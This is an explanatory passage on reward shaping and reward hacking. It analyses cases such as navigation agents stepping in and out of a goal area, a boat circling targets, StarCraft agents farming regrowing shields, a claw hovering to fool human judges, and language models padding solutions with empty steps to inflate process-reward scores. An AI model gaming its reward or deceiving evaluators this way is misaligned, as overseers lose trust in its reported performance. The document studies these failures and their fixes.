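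When the agent's position is known, a simple fix is to use the potential x + y, where x counts columns from the left and y counts rows from the top. This potential rises with each useful move and falls with each move back. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a fix for designers who can only say which actions they want to encourage. Their method trains a second set of estimates, one for each action in each state, on the negative of the designer's bonus, and uses them as a potential that changes during training. On the grid, agents with this version of the bonus learned much faster than agents without a bonus.

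*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Harutyunyan, showed that the method can still change which policy is best. The potential left over from the start of an episode would be harmless if it depended only on the state, but here it also depends on the agent's first action, so it can favour one action over another. The 2015 paper had assumed that setting all the potentials to zero before training would remove the problem, but they do not stay at zero once training begins.

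Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. They proposed instead to let the designer's advice directly influence the agent's choice of actions. This influence starts strong and fades to zero, so bad advice can waste time early in training but cannot determine the agent's final behavior. In their experiments, this method sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the best policy when the advice was misleading.

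### A football player that vibrated

The 1999 paper that proved the theorem on potential-based shaping cites the bicycle as one of the faults that prompted it. The paper calls the circles "tiny", although they were 40 to 100 metres across. Ng and colleagues also describe a case they heard about from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a simulated football player. Because possession matters in football, Andre and Teller rewarded the player for touching the ball. The player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

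This reward was given for each touch of the ball rather than for distance covered. The bicycle had to retreat before it could earn reward for the same metres again, so a penalty for retreating would have cancelled the gain. The football player had to move only slightly away from the ball before touching it again. Penalising that movement would not have solved the problem if each touch still earned a separate point. A potential-based version would assign a value to having the ball, add it to the player's reward when the player gains possession and subtract the same amount when it loses possession, so extra touches would earn nothing.

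Harutyunyan and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it. They gave the agent a bonus for each push toward the side on which the pole was leaning. This did much less damage than the bonus on the grid, because the task was to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, and a repeated cycle of corrections does that. But a perfectly upright pole needs no correction and earns no bonus, so the extra reward favours a pole that wobbles.

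The evidence for the vibrating player is weaker than for the bicycle. It is a second-hand account of a few sentences, with no description of the training method or of how often the behaviour appeared. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a simulated football team that they entered in the 1998 RoboCup competition, but does not mention a vibrating player. They bred this team by genetic programming, which keeps the best-scoring programs and recombines and alters them at random.

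The scoring rules for that team did reward players for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but Andre and Teller limited the harm this could do. They ranked six kinds of success and scaled the rewards so that each outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking it in hundredths and scoring a goal in whole points. The score for kicking also had a maximum, so a player that only kicked could never earn as much as one that scored. Once a team had learned to score, the smaller rewards had almost no effect on which programs survived. Andre and Teller's team won one match, lost one and drew one, and 17 teams finished above it.

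## Indoor navigation agents that step in and out of the goal area

The best-documented case of this flaw comes from agents that search a building for the place shown in a photograph. Researchers published the flawed reward formula and a map of the path an agent walked while exploiting it. They also compared agents trained with and without the flaw.

In image-goal navigation, a simulator puts the agent at a random spot in a 3D scan of a real building and gives it a photograph taken elsewhere in the building. Without a map, the agent must find where the photograph was taken and stop within a metre of that spot. In the usual set-up, it has a single forward-facing camera and can walk 25 centimetres forward, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

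### The usual reward and the bonus for turning

The usual reward combines a bonus for stopping near the goal, a term that adds reward when the agent moves closer and subtracts it when the agent moves away, and a small penalty for every step. Distance is measured along the shortest walkable route. *RVN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for navigation among obstacles, still uses this combination. It gives 1 point at the goal, subtracts 0.1 for a collision, and on every other step gives the reduction in distance minus 0.01.

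Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022), in *Zero Experience Required*, objected that such a reward ignores what the agent is looking at. An agent with a photograph of an oven could stop beside the oven while facing a book on the counter, and it would still get the full payment. It might then never learn to connect the photograph with what it sees. Their reward is the ZER reward mentioned earlier, which adds a bonus for turning:

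reward per step = [d(before) − d(after)] + inside × [α(before) − α(after)] − 0.01

Here α is the angle, in radians, between the direction the agent faces and the direction the camera faced. A half-turn is π, or about 3.14. The factor "inside" is 1 if the agent is within a metre of the camera's position after the step, and 0 otherwise. The agent also gets 5 points for stopping within this distance, and 5 more if it then faces within 25 degrees of the camera's direction.

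The turning bonus is two-sided, but only inside the circle. Among agents that trained with photographs from varied angles, it raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 22.0% to 29.2%.

### What one lap earns

In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained a more capable agent with the same reward and found that it learned to avoid ending the episode. It walked into the circle, turned to face the camera's direction, walked out, turned back and repeated this.

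To work out the points for one lap, suppose the camera faced north and the agent starts 1.1 metres north of the camera's position, facing south. It steps into the circle, makes a half-turn in six steps, steps out and makes another half-turn.

| Move | Steps | Distance bonus | Turning bonus (ZER) | Turning bonus (repaired) | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in, facing south | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
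| Turn to face north | 6 | 0 | +3.14 | +3.14 | −0.06 |
| Step out, facing north | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −3.14 | −0.01 |
| Turn to face south | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| **Total** | **14** | **0** | **+3.14** | **0** | **−0.14** |

Under the ZER reward, an agent that steps in and out of the goal circle earns 3.00 points per lap after the step cost. The distance bonus sums to zero over a lap because the agent ends where it began. The turning bonus adds up to a gain because the agent earns points for the half-turn it makes inside the circle and loses none for the half-turn outside.

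Four laps therefore earn more than the 10 points for a perfect finish. An agent that reaches the circle with 900 steps left has time for 64 laps, worth about 192 points. Lapping is still better with discounting, though by less. With a discount factor of 0.99, lapping forever is worth 22.2 points, while stepping in, turning and stopping is worth 12.5. The reward for a perfect finish would have to be about 20 points, twice its actual size, for stopping to be better.

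Raising the step penalty would be a poor remedy. It would have to be 0.22 points, or 22 times its actual size, to make this lap unprofitable. An agent that needed 100 steps to find the goal would then lose 22 points to earn 10, so it would do better to stop immediately.

The exploit also depends on which angle the designer measures. Yadav and colleagues describe it in their appendix as the angle to the goal's location, but in open space a lap would not earn a net reward under that definition. An agent that can only walk forward has to face roughly toward the goal to enter the circle, and sideways or away from it to leave, so it would turn away from the goal overall while inside and lose points. The lap earns a net reward because ZER compares the agent's direction with the camera's, and an agent can face north while walking into the circle or out of it.

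### Setting the angle to π outside the circle

Yadav and colleagues kept the turning bonus but changed the angle it uses. The angle is still α inside the circle, but it is π everywhere outside, whichever way the agent faces. The bonus on each step is the reduction in this angle, including on steps that cross the edge of the circle.

An agent that leaves the circle facing north goes from an angle of 0 to an angle of π, so it loses 3.14 points, the same amount it gained by turning. With the repaired reward, the agent loses 0.14 points over the lap in the table. The gain and loss from the angle cancel on any route in and out because each state now has a single angle value, as the proof for potential-based shaping requires.

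Any fixed value outside the circle would make the turning bonus for a lap sum to zero, but π is the largest possible angle, so the agent never loses points by entering the circle. If it enters facing the right way, it gains 3.14 points at once. If the value outside were 0, an agent that entered facing the wrong way would lose up to 3.14 points, and it might learn to stay out before it discovered the reward for stopping.

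The repaired bonus is a plain difference, without the discount factor that the theorem requires. This matters slightly because the agent earns points for turning and loses them a few steps later by leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay makes a lap worth about 0.12 points before the step cost of 0.13 points. The agent therefore still loses slightly by making a lap, and it earns far more by finishing.

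### What the repair changed

Yadav and colleagues compared the two rewards on two kinds of agent. The smaller used a ResNet, an older type of image-processing network, and learned from scratch. The larger used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. The researchers had pretrained this transformer to fill in missing parts of indoor images. Both agents learned to navigate in 72 buildings, and the researchers then tested them on the same 4,200 episodes in 14 others.

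They measured success and *SPL* (success weighted by path length). A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent walked, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. SPL is the average score over all episodes, given here as a percentage. The last column shows SPL divided by the success rate, which is the average efficiency of the successful routes.

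| Agent | Reward | Success | SPL | Efficiency of successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ZER | 60.6% | 27.9% | 46% |
| ResNet | Repaired | 59.9% | 33.5% | 56% |
| Vision transformer | ZER | 76.5% | 44.1% | 58% |
| Vision transformer | Repaired | 82.0% | 58.7% | 72% |

The ResNet's success rate changed by only 0.7 points, which could be chance, but its routes became clearly more efficient. The transformer improved on both measures, though much more in SPL than in success rate. Laps could explain this pattern. Each one adds half a metre of walking, so an agent that makes a few laps and then stops still counts as successful but has a lower SPL. Yadav and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they give a single figure for each combination, without the spread over repeated training runs.

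The training record gives more direct evidence. After about 300 million steps with the ZER reward, the transformer's training reward rose sharply while its success and SPL in the test buildings dropped. With the repaired reward, performance kept improving over the full 500 million steps.

The table understates the damage, because Yadav and colleagues tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the version with the highest success rate. The 76.5% is therefore the agent's best result under the ZER reward, not its result at the end of training. Reporting only the best version could also hide the exploit, because a team may discard the versions that walk in laps before anyone watches them.

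### Whether earlier agents were too small to find the exploit

Yadav and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it becomes apparent only at sufficient scale. Training length cannot be the whole explanation, because Al-Halah and colleagues also trained for 500 million steps in 72 buildings from the same collection, well past the point at which the transformer began to exploit the reward.

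But their agent was much weaker. It used a small nine-layer ResNet and succeeded in only 29.2% of test episodes. An agent has to find the circle before it can walk in and out of it, and must recognise the view in the photograph to know which way to turn, so a weak agent gets few chances to learn that a lap earns reward.

Their results may contain a trace of the exploit. On the easiest goals, between 1.5 and 3 metres from the start, adding the turning bonus to the plain distance reward barely changed success, from 32.9% to 32.3%. But SPL fell from 26.2% to 22.7%, so the efficiency of successful routes dropped from about 80% to 70%. For a goal 2.25 metres away, that is roughly 40 extra centimetres of walking, slightly less than one lap. For agents trained with varied photographs, adding the bonus also reduced efficiency, from 86% to 72%.

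This is suggestive at best, because Al-Halah and colleagues do not describe any laps, and their agents may have moved around near the goal just to find the right view.

A capable agent does not necessarily find the exploit either, at least not quickly. *Think before Go* describes an agent that reached 93.4% success with the ZER reward, and does not mention it repeatedly stepping in and out of the goal area. That agent's navigation policy trained for only 20 million steps, compared with the 300 million that the transformer needed.

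The suggestion about scale is therefore plausible if scale means training a capable agent for a long time. Only the transformer clearly met both conditions. But these systems differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have varied ability and training time separately.

### Pacing that earns points and pacing that does not

The ZER reward has stayed in use since the repair appeared, including in *REGNav* (2025) and *Think before Go*. Other papers avoid the flaw. *Omni-IGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the repaired form, with the angle set to π beyond one metre, for a drone that searches with four cameras. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) replaces the turning bonus with a penalty at each step that shrinks as the robot's view comes to match the photograph, so turning the right way can only reduce the penalty, not earn points.

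*Think before Go* attributes the back-and-forth movements it reports under the ZER reward to a different cause, confusion in ambiguous corridors and after wrong turns. An agent that turns left and then right earns nothing and loses 0.02 points, which is very little beside the 10 points for a perfect finish, so it has only a weak reason to avoid these movements.

On a map, confused pacing can look much like the laps in *OVRL-v2*, but the two problems develop differently. The laps cluster at the edge of the goal area, and further training can make them more frequent because the agent gets better at collecting the bonus. The training reward then rises while success falls. Confused pacing can happen anywhere in the building and lowers the training reward. It should decrease when the agent gets better information about where to go.

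One result in *Think before Go* fits the second description. A separate model uses the camera images and the photograph to give the agent short instructions, such as to walk to the end of a hallway. Adding these instructions raised SPL from 63.5% to 66.2% without any change to the reward. Some of the pacing could still have been laps, since the paper does not report how much of it took place near the goal.

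The same team then added a penalty for wandering. The penalty grows with the distance walked, plus 0.02 points whenever the agent is somewhere it has already been, and a weight scales the total. SPL rose to 71.2% and success rose slightly to 94.0%. Using only one of the two terms also raised SPL, but lowered success by almost two percentage points.

An agent that faces the penalty from the start may learn to stand still, because it loses points for moving and does not yet know how to reach the goal. The team therefore trained with the ZER reward first and switched the penalty on later, for about 10 million steps.

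A penalty like this discourages confused pacing but would not close the loophole in the ZER reward. A lap covers half a metre in 14 steps, so a penalty with a weight of 1 would remove at most 0.78 of the 3.00 points, leaving the agent about 2.2 points per lap. That weight is already severe, since it would cancel the entire distance bonus for walking straight to the goal.

Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, trained a robot to find a position from which it could see a given target. Its distance bonus was two-sided, but it also received up to 0.2 points per step for facing toward the target, even with a wall in between. The robot often earned points by rotating back and forth on the spot until time ran out.

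A robot that stayed in place and kept facing almost directly at the target earned about 0.15 points per step after a 0.05-point step penalty, or about 15 points over a 100-step episode. It lost 10 points for running out of time, which left about 5. Success earned more, but a robot that set off and hit something lost 10 points and ended the episode. As with the bicycle, the learner may have learned a behavior that earned a modest reward reliably.

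Penalising retreat would not have stopped the robot from turning in place, because it earned points for the direction it faced, not for progress. Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 points for staying within about 9 centimetres of the same spot for several steps. With this penalty, the robot lost at least 0.35 points per step by turning in place. Adding points for turning toward the target and subtracting the same number for turning away would also have removed the reward for staying put, without penalising a robot that needed several steps to turn around.

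When pacing earns nothing, designers have other options besides a general penalty for wandering. In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026) worked with a 6,000-kilogram vehicle, for which even small steering oscillations are undesirable. To the two-sided bonuses they added penalties for wobbling, including one for reversing the direction of rotation when the vehicle already faces the goal. They acknowledge that these terms are not potential-based and are meant to change which behaviour is best. They also restrict the controls directly, setting the vehicle's angular acceleration to zero when it is well aligned and turning slowly.

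Another approach is to measure progress more precisely. *GLST* (2026) rewards a robot only for getting closer to its current goal than it has been before. *ADAPT* (2026), which describes a robot that navigates by sound and depth, rewards approach and penalizes retreat, but measures progress by the number of actions still needed to reach the goal instead of by distance. Turning on the spot doesn't change the distance, so a distance bonus can't show the robot whether it turned the right way. The number of remaining actions falls when the robot turns toward a usable route and rises when it turns away. The rewards for turning left and then right still sum to zero, apart from the step penalty, but the robot learns immediately which turn was wrong.

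## Racing and StarCraft: targets that return and shields that regrow

In the cases so far, the agent had to undo its own progress before it could earn the same reward again. The bicycle rode away from its goal, and the navigation agent walked out of the circle. In some games, the environment undoes the progress instead. A target that a boat has knocked over stands up again, or an enemy's shield grows back, and the agent can earn the same points again without retreating.

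### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. They score points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect good racing and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning agents.

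The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The 20% figure is weak evidence of skill, because the human players were presumably trying to win the race. It matters more that, as OpenAI also reports, circling scored more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way. The bicycle would have earned more by riding straight, but the boat's loop was better than racing under its reward, and more training would only have made the loop more efficient.

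A boat that circles the same targets can outscore one that finishes the race, even if it earns points more slowly. Suppose a course has 60 targets worth one point each and takes two minutes to finish, while three targets in a lagoon come back every ten seconds. The racing boat earns 30 points a minute and the circling boat only 18. But the racing boat stops earning points after two minutes, and the circling boat passes its total of 60 after three minutes and 20 seconds. If the episode lasts five minutes, the circling boat ends with 90.

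A bonus for finishing might not stop the circling. With a five-minute limit, the boat can circle for three minutes and race for two, which earns 54 points for circling, 60 for racing and the whole bonus. A two-minute limit works better in this example, because the boat has to choose between 60 points for racing and 36 for circling.

### What a returning target has in common with a distance bonus

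A returning target resembles a one-sided distance bonus because the agent gains a point when the target falls and loses nothing when it stands up again. But there is no retreat to penalize, so a two-sided distance bonus would leave the reward for each hit in place, as with the football player that vibrated beside the ball.

The penalty would have to apply when the target reappears. The potential is then the number of fallen targets, so a lap of the lagoon earns no net reward. But a boat that races as intended also loses points as targets stand up behind it, so the reward for each hit soon disappears and gives little guidance about where to go next. Position along the course is a better potential because only the boat's movement changes it. The designer could also reward each target only once.

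DeepMind (2020) describes the case similarly, treating the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles because it was not potential-based. That fairly describes what the designers intended, but the theorem says that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies under a base reward, and OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing. If the score was the whole reward, making it potential-based would have left every policy equally good, so the agent would have had no reason to circle for points or to race.

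Dharna and colleagues point out that the game's layout mattered as much as the scoring. With slightly different target positions or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. A designer therefore can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether it will fail on a particular course.

OpenAI suggested three other remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could judge the agent's behaviour during training, and a little feedback might have been enough here. Or an agent could learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, although it might also learn a wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road is never very serious.

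Human judgement can also fail. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object.

### Distance along the track, and why a lap may earn points

A racing reward can avoid targets by measuring progress along the track. Let p be the car's distance from the starting line along the middle of the road, and let the reward at each step be p(after) − p(before). Driving forward earns a point per metre, reversing loses a point per metre, and circling on a wide stretch of road earns nothing.

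On a closed circuit, the program has to add the length of the track to the formula's result each time the car crosses the line going forward. Suppose the track is 5,000 metres long and the car crosses the line from p = 4,990 to p = 10. It has driven 20 metres, but without this correction the formula gives −4,980, so the car would do better to stop just before the line.

With this correction, a full lap earns 5,000 points even though it brings the car back to where it started. No potential that depends only on the car's position could produce that, because the changes in such a potential cancel around any loop. This is acceptable here because the task is to complete laps. The state of a race includes the number of completed laps, so the car is in a new state each time it crosses the line, and the potential is the total distance raced. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the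 total reward is the distance covered, so the fastest car earns the most.

The correction must also apply to backward crossings. If the program adds 5,000 for forward crossings but doesn't subtract it for backward ones, reversing from p = 10 to p = 4,990 earns 4,980 points. Driving forward again earns the correct 20, so the car can collect 5,000 points, the reward for a whole lap, by moving 20 metres back and 20 metres forward.

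A natural way to compute p from a car's position is to take the nearest point on the road's centre line, but this creates a less obvious loophole. If the track is a circle, the car can leave the road and drive in a tiny circle around the centre of the infield. The nearest point on the centre line then moves around the entire track, and the car earns a full lap's reward in a few seconds. A lap reward therefore needs a rule that the car must stay on the road, such as ending the episode when it leaves.

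For drones that fly through a series of gates, the equivalent reward is the reduction in distance to the next gate. When the drone passes a gate, the next one becomes the target and the distance jumps from almost zero to perhaps 30 metres. The program has to measure the distances before and after each step to the same gate, or the drone will lose 30 points each time it passes one.

### Crossing the same checkpoint again

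Checkpoints are simpler to program than continuous progress, but they bring back the problem of repeated reward. Suppose a track has a checkpoint every 50 metres, each worth one point, with no penalty for crossing it backwards. A car that takes four seconds to reverse over the line and cross it again earns 0.25 points per second. A car that races at 40 metres per second earns 0.8 points per second, so a good driver has no reason to go back.

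A beginner that drives slower than 12.5 metres per second (45 kilometres an hour) earns more reward by shuttling over one line than by driving around the track. As with the bicycle, the learner may settle on the easier behaviour. Researchers will miss this if they only test whether a fast car could gain by shuttling.

Subtracting a point for each backward crossing, as one of the racing systems described earlier does, removes the gain from shuttling back and forth across a line that spans the whole road. But if the agent can go around the end of the line, it can avoid the penalty. A drone, for example, can fly through a gate, turn back outside the frame and fly through again without ever crossing backward.

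A two-sided reward for distance to the next gate does not have this gap, because the drone earns nothing from the loop, whichever route it takes back. If the designer also wants to reward the drone for passing each gate, the program has to record which gates the drone has already passed.

### Battles against enemies with shields

In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which armies fight in real time, the lost progress is damage to an enemy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced 14 small battles for testing agents that have to cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in program controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learning agents.

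Samvelyan and colleagues measure success in their benchmark, SMAC, by the share of battles won. SMAC offers a matching reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its default is a shaped reward for damage, kills and winning. The researchers encourage everyone to use the default so that results are comparable. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports that in most of the battles, agents can hardly learn at all from wins and losses alone.

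According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a simplified version of the benchmark, the agents earn one point for each point of health or shield an enemy loses, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The program then rescales the rewards so that the total should lie between 0 and 20.

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields on top of their health. An attacker has to remove the shield before it can reduce the unit's health, and the shield grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while. In a first-hand account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, Mikayel Samvelyan says that when the agents had the chance to eliminate Protoss units, they instead let the shields recover, damaged them again and repeated the cycle.

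### What repeated damage earns

In one battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so the five together have 750 points to lose. The bonuses for five kills and a win add 250, so a straightforward victory earns 1,000 points before rescaling.

Suppose now that the agents earn points for every loss of shield and lose none when a shield grows back.

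| Outcome | Damage | Kills | Win | Total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win with no shields regrown | 750 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Win after all five shields regrow once | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 1,250 | 25 |
| Defeat on time, no kills, all shields regrown four times | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 | 25 |

Removing all five shields a second time earns 250 points, more than the 200 for winning. In the last row, the agents lose the battle without ever reducing an enemy's health, yet they earn more than they would for a clean victory. They earn the most if they keep removing shields until shortly before the time limit and then win.

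The totals ignore how long a shield takes to recover. *JaxMARL* (2023), which includes a remake of the benchmark, reports that a shield starts to grow back after ten seconds without combat, and concludes that shields are unlikely to recover during one of these battles. That is reasonable for a short fight, but Stalkers can't beat Zealots at close range, so they have to shoot, run away and shoot again, which Samvelyan and colleagues say takes at least 100 steps. While the Stalkers shoot at one Zealot, the others may have time to recover, so a team that is only trying to win can still collect some extra reward.

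Delay also matters because of discounting. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a steady reward is worth 100 times the reward per step. Suppose a single Zealot is left and the shot that kills it earns 210 points. The agents would need more than 2.1 points per step from its shield to gain by sparing it, so they would have to remove the full shield every 24 steps. A step is eight ticks of the game's clock, which runs at 16 ticks a second at normal speed. The ten-second wait alone therefore takes 20 steps, leaving four for the shield to grow back completely.

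When all five Zealots are alive but nearly dead, killing them earns 250 points. A steady 2.5 points per step from shields is worth the same, and the agents can earn that if each Zealot recovers its shield once every 100 steps, or 50 seconds. Farming shields is therefore much more attractive while several enemies are still alive, and a team that has learned to do it will avoid killing enemies early in the battle.

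It will also accept some risk of losing. Suppose the five Zealots have full health and no shields, so finishing the battle would earn 750 points. Ignoring discounting, waiting to earn another 250 points from shields is worthwhile if it adds less than a one-in-three chance of losing those 750.

### Rising rewards and falling wins

Samvelyan's account gives no figures, but Zawalski and colleagues ran into what looks like the same exploit. Their algorithm, MA-Trace, learned to win every battle in the benchmark except the one between Stalkers and Zealots. After a short period of training, the agents won that battle almost every time, but then the average reward per battle rose quickly while the share of wins fell and became unstable.

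Zawalski and colleagues infer the cause from these curves and the reward rule, writing that the agents "apparently" learned to keep enemies alive. The inference is strong. A team that wins without any shields growing back already earns the maximum of 20 points, so a team that wins almost every battle can gain almost nothing by fighting better. A sharp further rise has to come from points earned more than once. If the agents had simply become worse at fighting, both curves would have fallen.

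The same pattern appeared in the navigation experiments, where the transformer's training reward rose as its success rate fell. From the reward alone, this would have looked like the most successful part of training.

Six of the 14 battles have Protoss enemies, and MA-Trace learned to win five of those six. The exploit probably needs a team that can stop attacking without being killed. Stalkers already spend much of the battle running away, so they lose little by waiting for the enemy's shields to regrow. In most of the other battles against Protoss units, the enemy also has Stalkers that can shoot back.

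The same algorithm also controlled six Zealots in a battle against 24 Zerglings, small non-Protoss units without shields. One or two Zealots drew most of the enemy to the far side of the map and died there, while the others hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. Samvelyan and colleagues had expected the agents to block a narrow passage instead. The tactic was as unexpected as the shield farming, but it won the battle, and the agents had little reward to gain from prolonging it.

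### How the program counts a shield that grows back

The published formula is not enough to determine whether the exploit is possible. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the values of 10 and 200, writes the damage term as the sum of the changes in the enemies' health. A program can treat an increase in health in three ways. The table shows each one for a Zealot that loses its shield, regains it and loses it again.

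| Treatment of a regained shield | Shield lost | Shield regained | Shield lost again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract it | +50 | −50 | +50 | 50 |
| Ignore it | +50 | 0 | +50 | 100 |
| Count it as a positive change | +50 | +50 | +50 | 150 |

Subtracting regained shields makes the damage reward two-sided, so a cycle of damage and regrowth earns nothing. Ignoring them makes the reward one-sided. Counting them as positive is worse, because the agents earn points for damaging the enemy and again for letting it heal.

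There is evidence that the released benchmark did the last of these. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, a list of reported problems and proposed changes to the benchmark's code, includes a report called "Bug in Reward function" and a proposed change called "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Another title mentions a setting called "reward_only_positive".

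A simple programming choice would explain all three. A designer who wants only positive rewards could replace negative values with zero, which would ignore regained shields, or remove the minus sign, which would turn every loss of progress into a reward. Removing the sign would make the battle against the Zealots even easier to exploit, because agents that never killed anyone would need only two recoveries of all five shields, instead of four, to earn more than a clean victory.

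It is also unclear when the exploit disappeared. Dharna and colleagues say that it was patched, but not how. Zawalski and colleagues still saw signs of it in 2021, two years after the benchmark appeared. Ecosyste.ms lists both the bug report and the proposed change as open more than three years after submission. The maintainers may have fixed the code another way, or the patch may have reached only the original team's version. Researchers who use the benchmark would do well to check whether their copy still allows the exploit.

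The simplest repair is to subtract points when shields regrow. The agents would then sometimes lose points for a recovery they could not prevent, such as when one Zealot's shield regrows while they are shooting at another. They would regain those points by removing the shield again, so the total would still equal the net damage. *JaxMARL* avoids the problem by replacing the Protoss units' shields with extra health that does not regrow.

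Dropping the shaped reward would also end shield farming, but agents can exploit a reward for winning too. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark with Samvelyan, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping. The agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle fairly competently. Because the rewards rose, the team had thought the agents were learning to fight. The reward was already correct, so the team had to change what happened at the boundary.

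## Language models that repeat reasoning steps for credit

A language model that solves mathematics problems in writing learns slowly if only a correct final answer earns reward, just as the robot did when only reaching the door earned points. Researchers often use a second model to grade each step and give credit along the way.

### How a process reward model scores a solution

A *process reward model* scores the latest step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution so far. An *outcome reward model* gives a single score to the whole solution. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between scoring whether a step is correct in itself and scoring how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. For example, copying out the question is correct but contributes nothing.

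Training usually adds the scores up. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as the expected sum of the rewards for all the steps of a solution. With a separate reward for a correct answer, the total is

score₁ + score₂ + … + score_K + reward for a correct answer

where K is the number of steps. Suppose the problem asks for the price of 20 pens when a pack of four costs £3. A good solution has three steps: 20 pens are five packs, five packs cost £15, and the answer is £15. Suppose also that each correct step scores 0.95 and a correct answer earns 5 points.

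| Solution | Steps | Sum of scores | Correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three steps | 3 | 2.85 | 5 | 7.85 |
| The same, with the first step written ten extra times | 13 | 12.35 | 5 | 17.35 |
| The first step written 20 times, with no answer | 20 | 19.00 | 0 | 19.00 |

The step "20 pens are five packs" is true, so the model earns 0.95 each time it writes it. The model would earn the most by repeating the step and then answering, but the answer earns little more than five extra steps, so a model that runs out of space before answering loses very little.

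### What happened when a model trained on the sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the scores of a process reward model to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and later passes lowered it further.

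The solutions grew longer, with many more steps, but the steps became short and empty. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96. Later in the solution, it wrote single words and emoji. The whole solution scored 146.42 points. Each step could score at most 1 point and a correct answer added 5, so the solution had at least 142 steps.

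The emoji scored only 0.20, but low-scoring steps can add up to a higher total than high-scoring ones if they are short enough. In a solution with room for 300 words, 30 ten-word steps scoring 0.95 each total 28.5 points, while 150 two-word steps scoring 0.20 each total 30.

The way Gao and colleagues labelled the training data may explain why empty steps scored so well. For each step in a sample solution, a larger model tried eight times to finish from there, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step rarely prevents a capable model from reaching the right answer, so it tends to count as correct.

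Gao and colleagues also checked the reward directly, without training. They padded correct solutions with nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, with copies of a middle step, or with copies of the final sentence. Solutions padded with nonsense or with copies of a middle step had far higher summed scores than the originals.

Two common remedies also failed this check. One subtracts a penalty for each step, but any useless step that scores more than the penalty still raises the total. The other divides the total by the number of steps. This stops the reward from growing without limit, but copies of a high-scoring step still raise the average. If three steps score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.95, their average is 0.85, and ten more copies of the last one raise it to 0.93.

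### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the scores. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, however often the model repeats it, and an emoji that scores 0.20 gets −0.70. Since no step can get a positive reward, the model cannot increase its total reward by padding. However, it can avoid penalties by writing fewer steps, much as a walking robot can by falling over early.

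The second change, *Delta*, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

reward for step k = score_k − score_(k+1)

The last step earns nothing from the process reward model, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. For a solution of four steps, the sum is

(score₁ − score₂) + (score₂ − score₃) + score₃ + 0 = score₁

The scores in the middle cancel, as the potentials did in the proof for potential-based shaping. The process reward for a whole solution is therefore at most 1, however many steps it has.

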